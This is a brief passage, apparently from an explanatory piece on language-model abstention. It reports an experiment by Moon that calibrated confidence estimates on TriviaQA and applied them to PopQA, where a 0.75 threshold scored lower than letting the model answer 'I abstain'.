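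The threshold then depends on confidence estimates that stay accurate on new questions. Moon calibrated such estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which has questions about both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, using these estimates scored lower than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".
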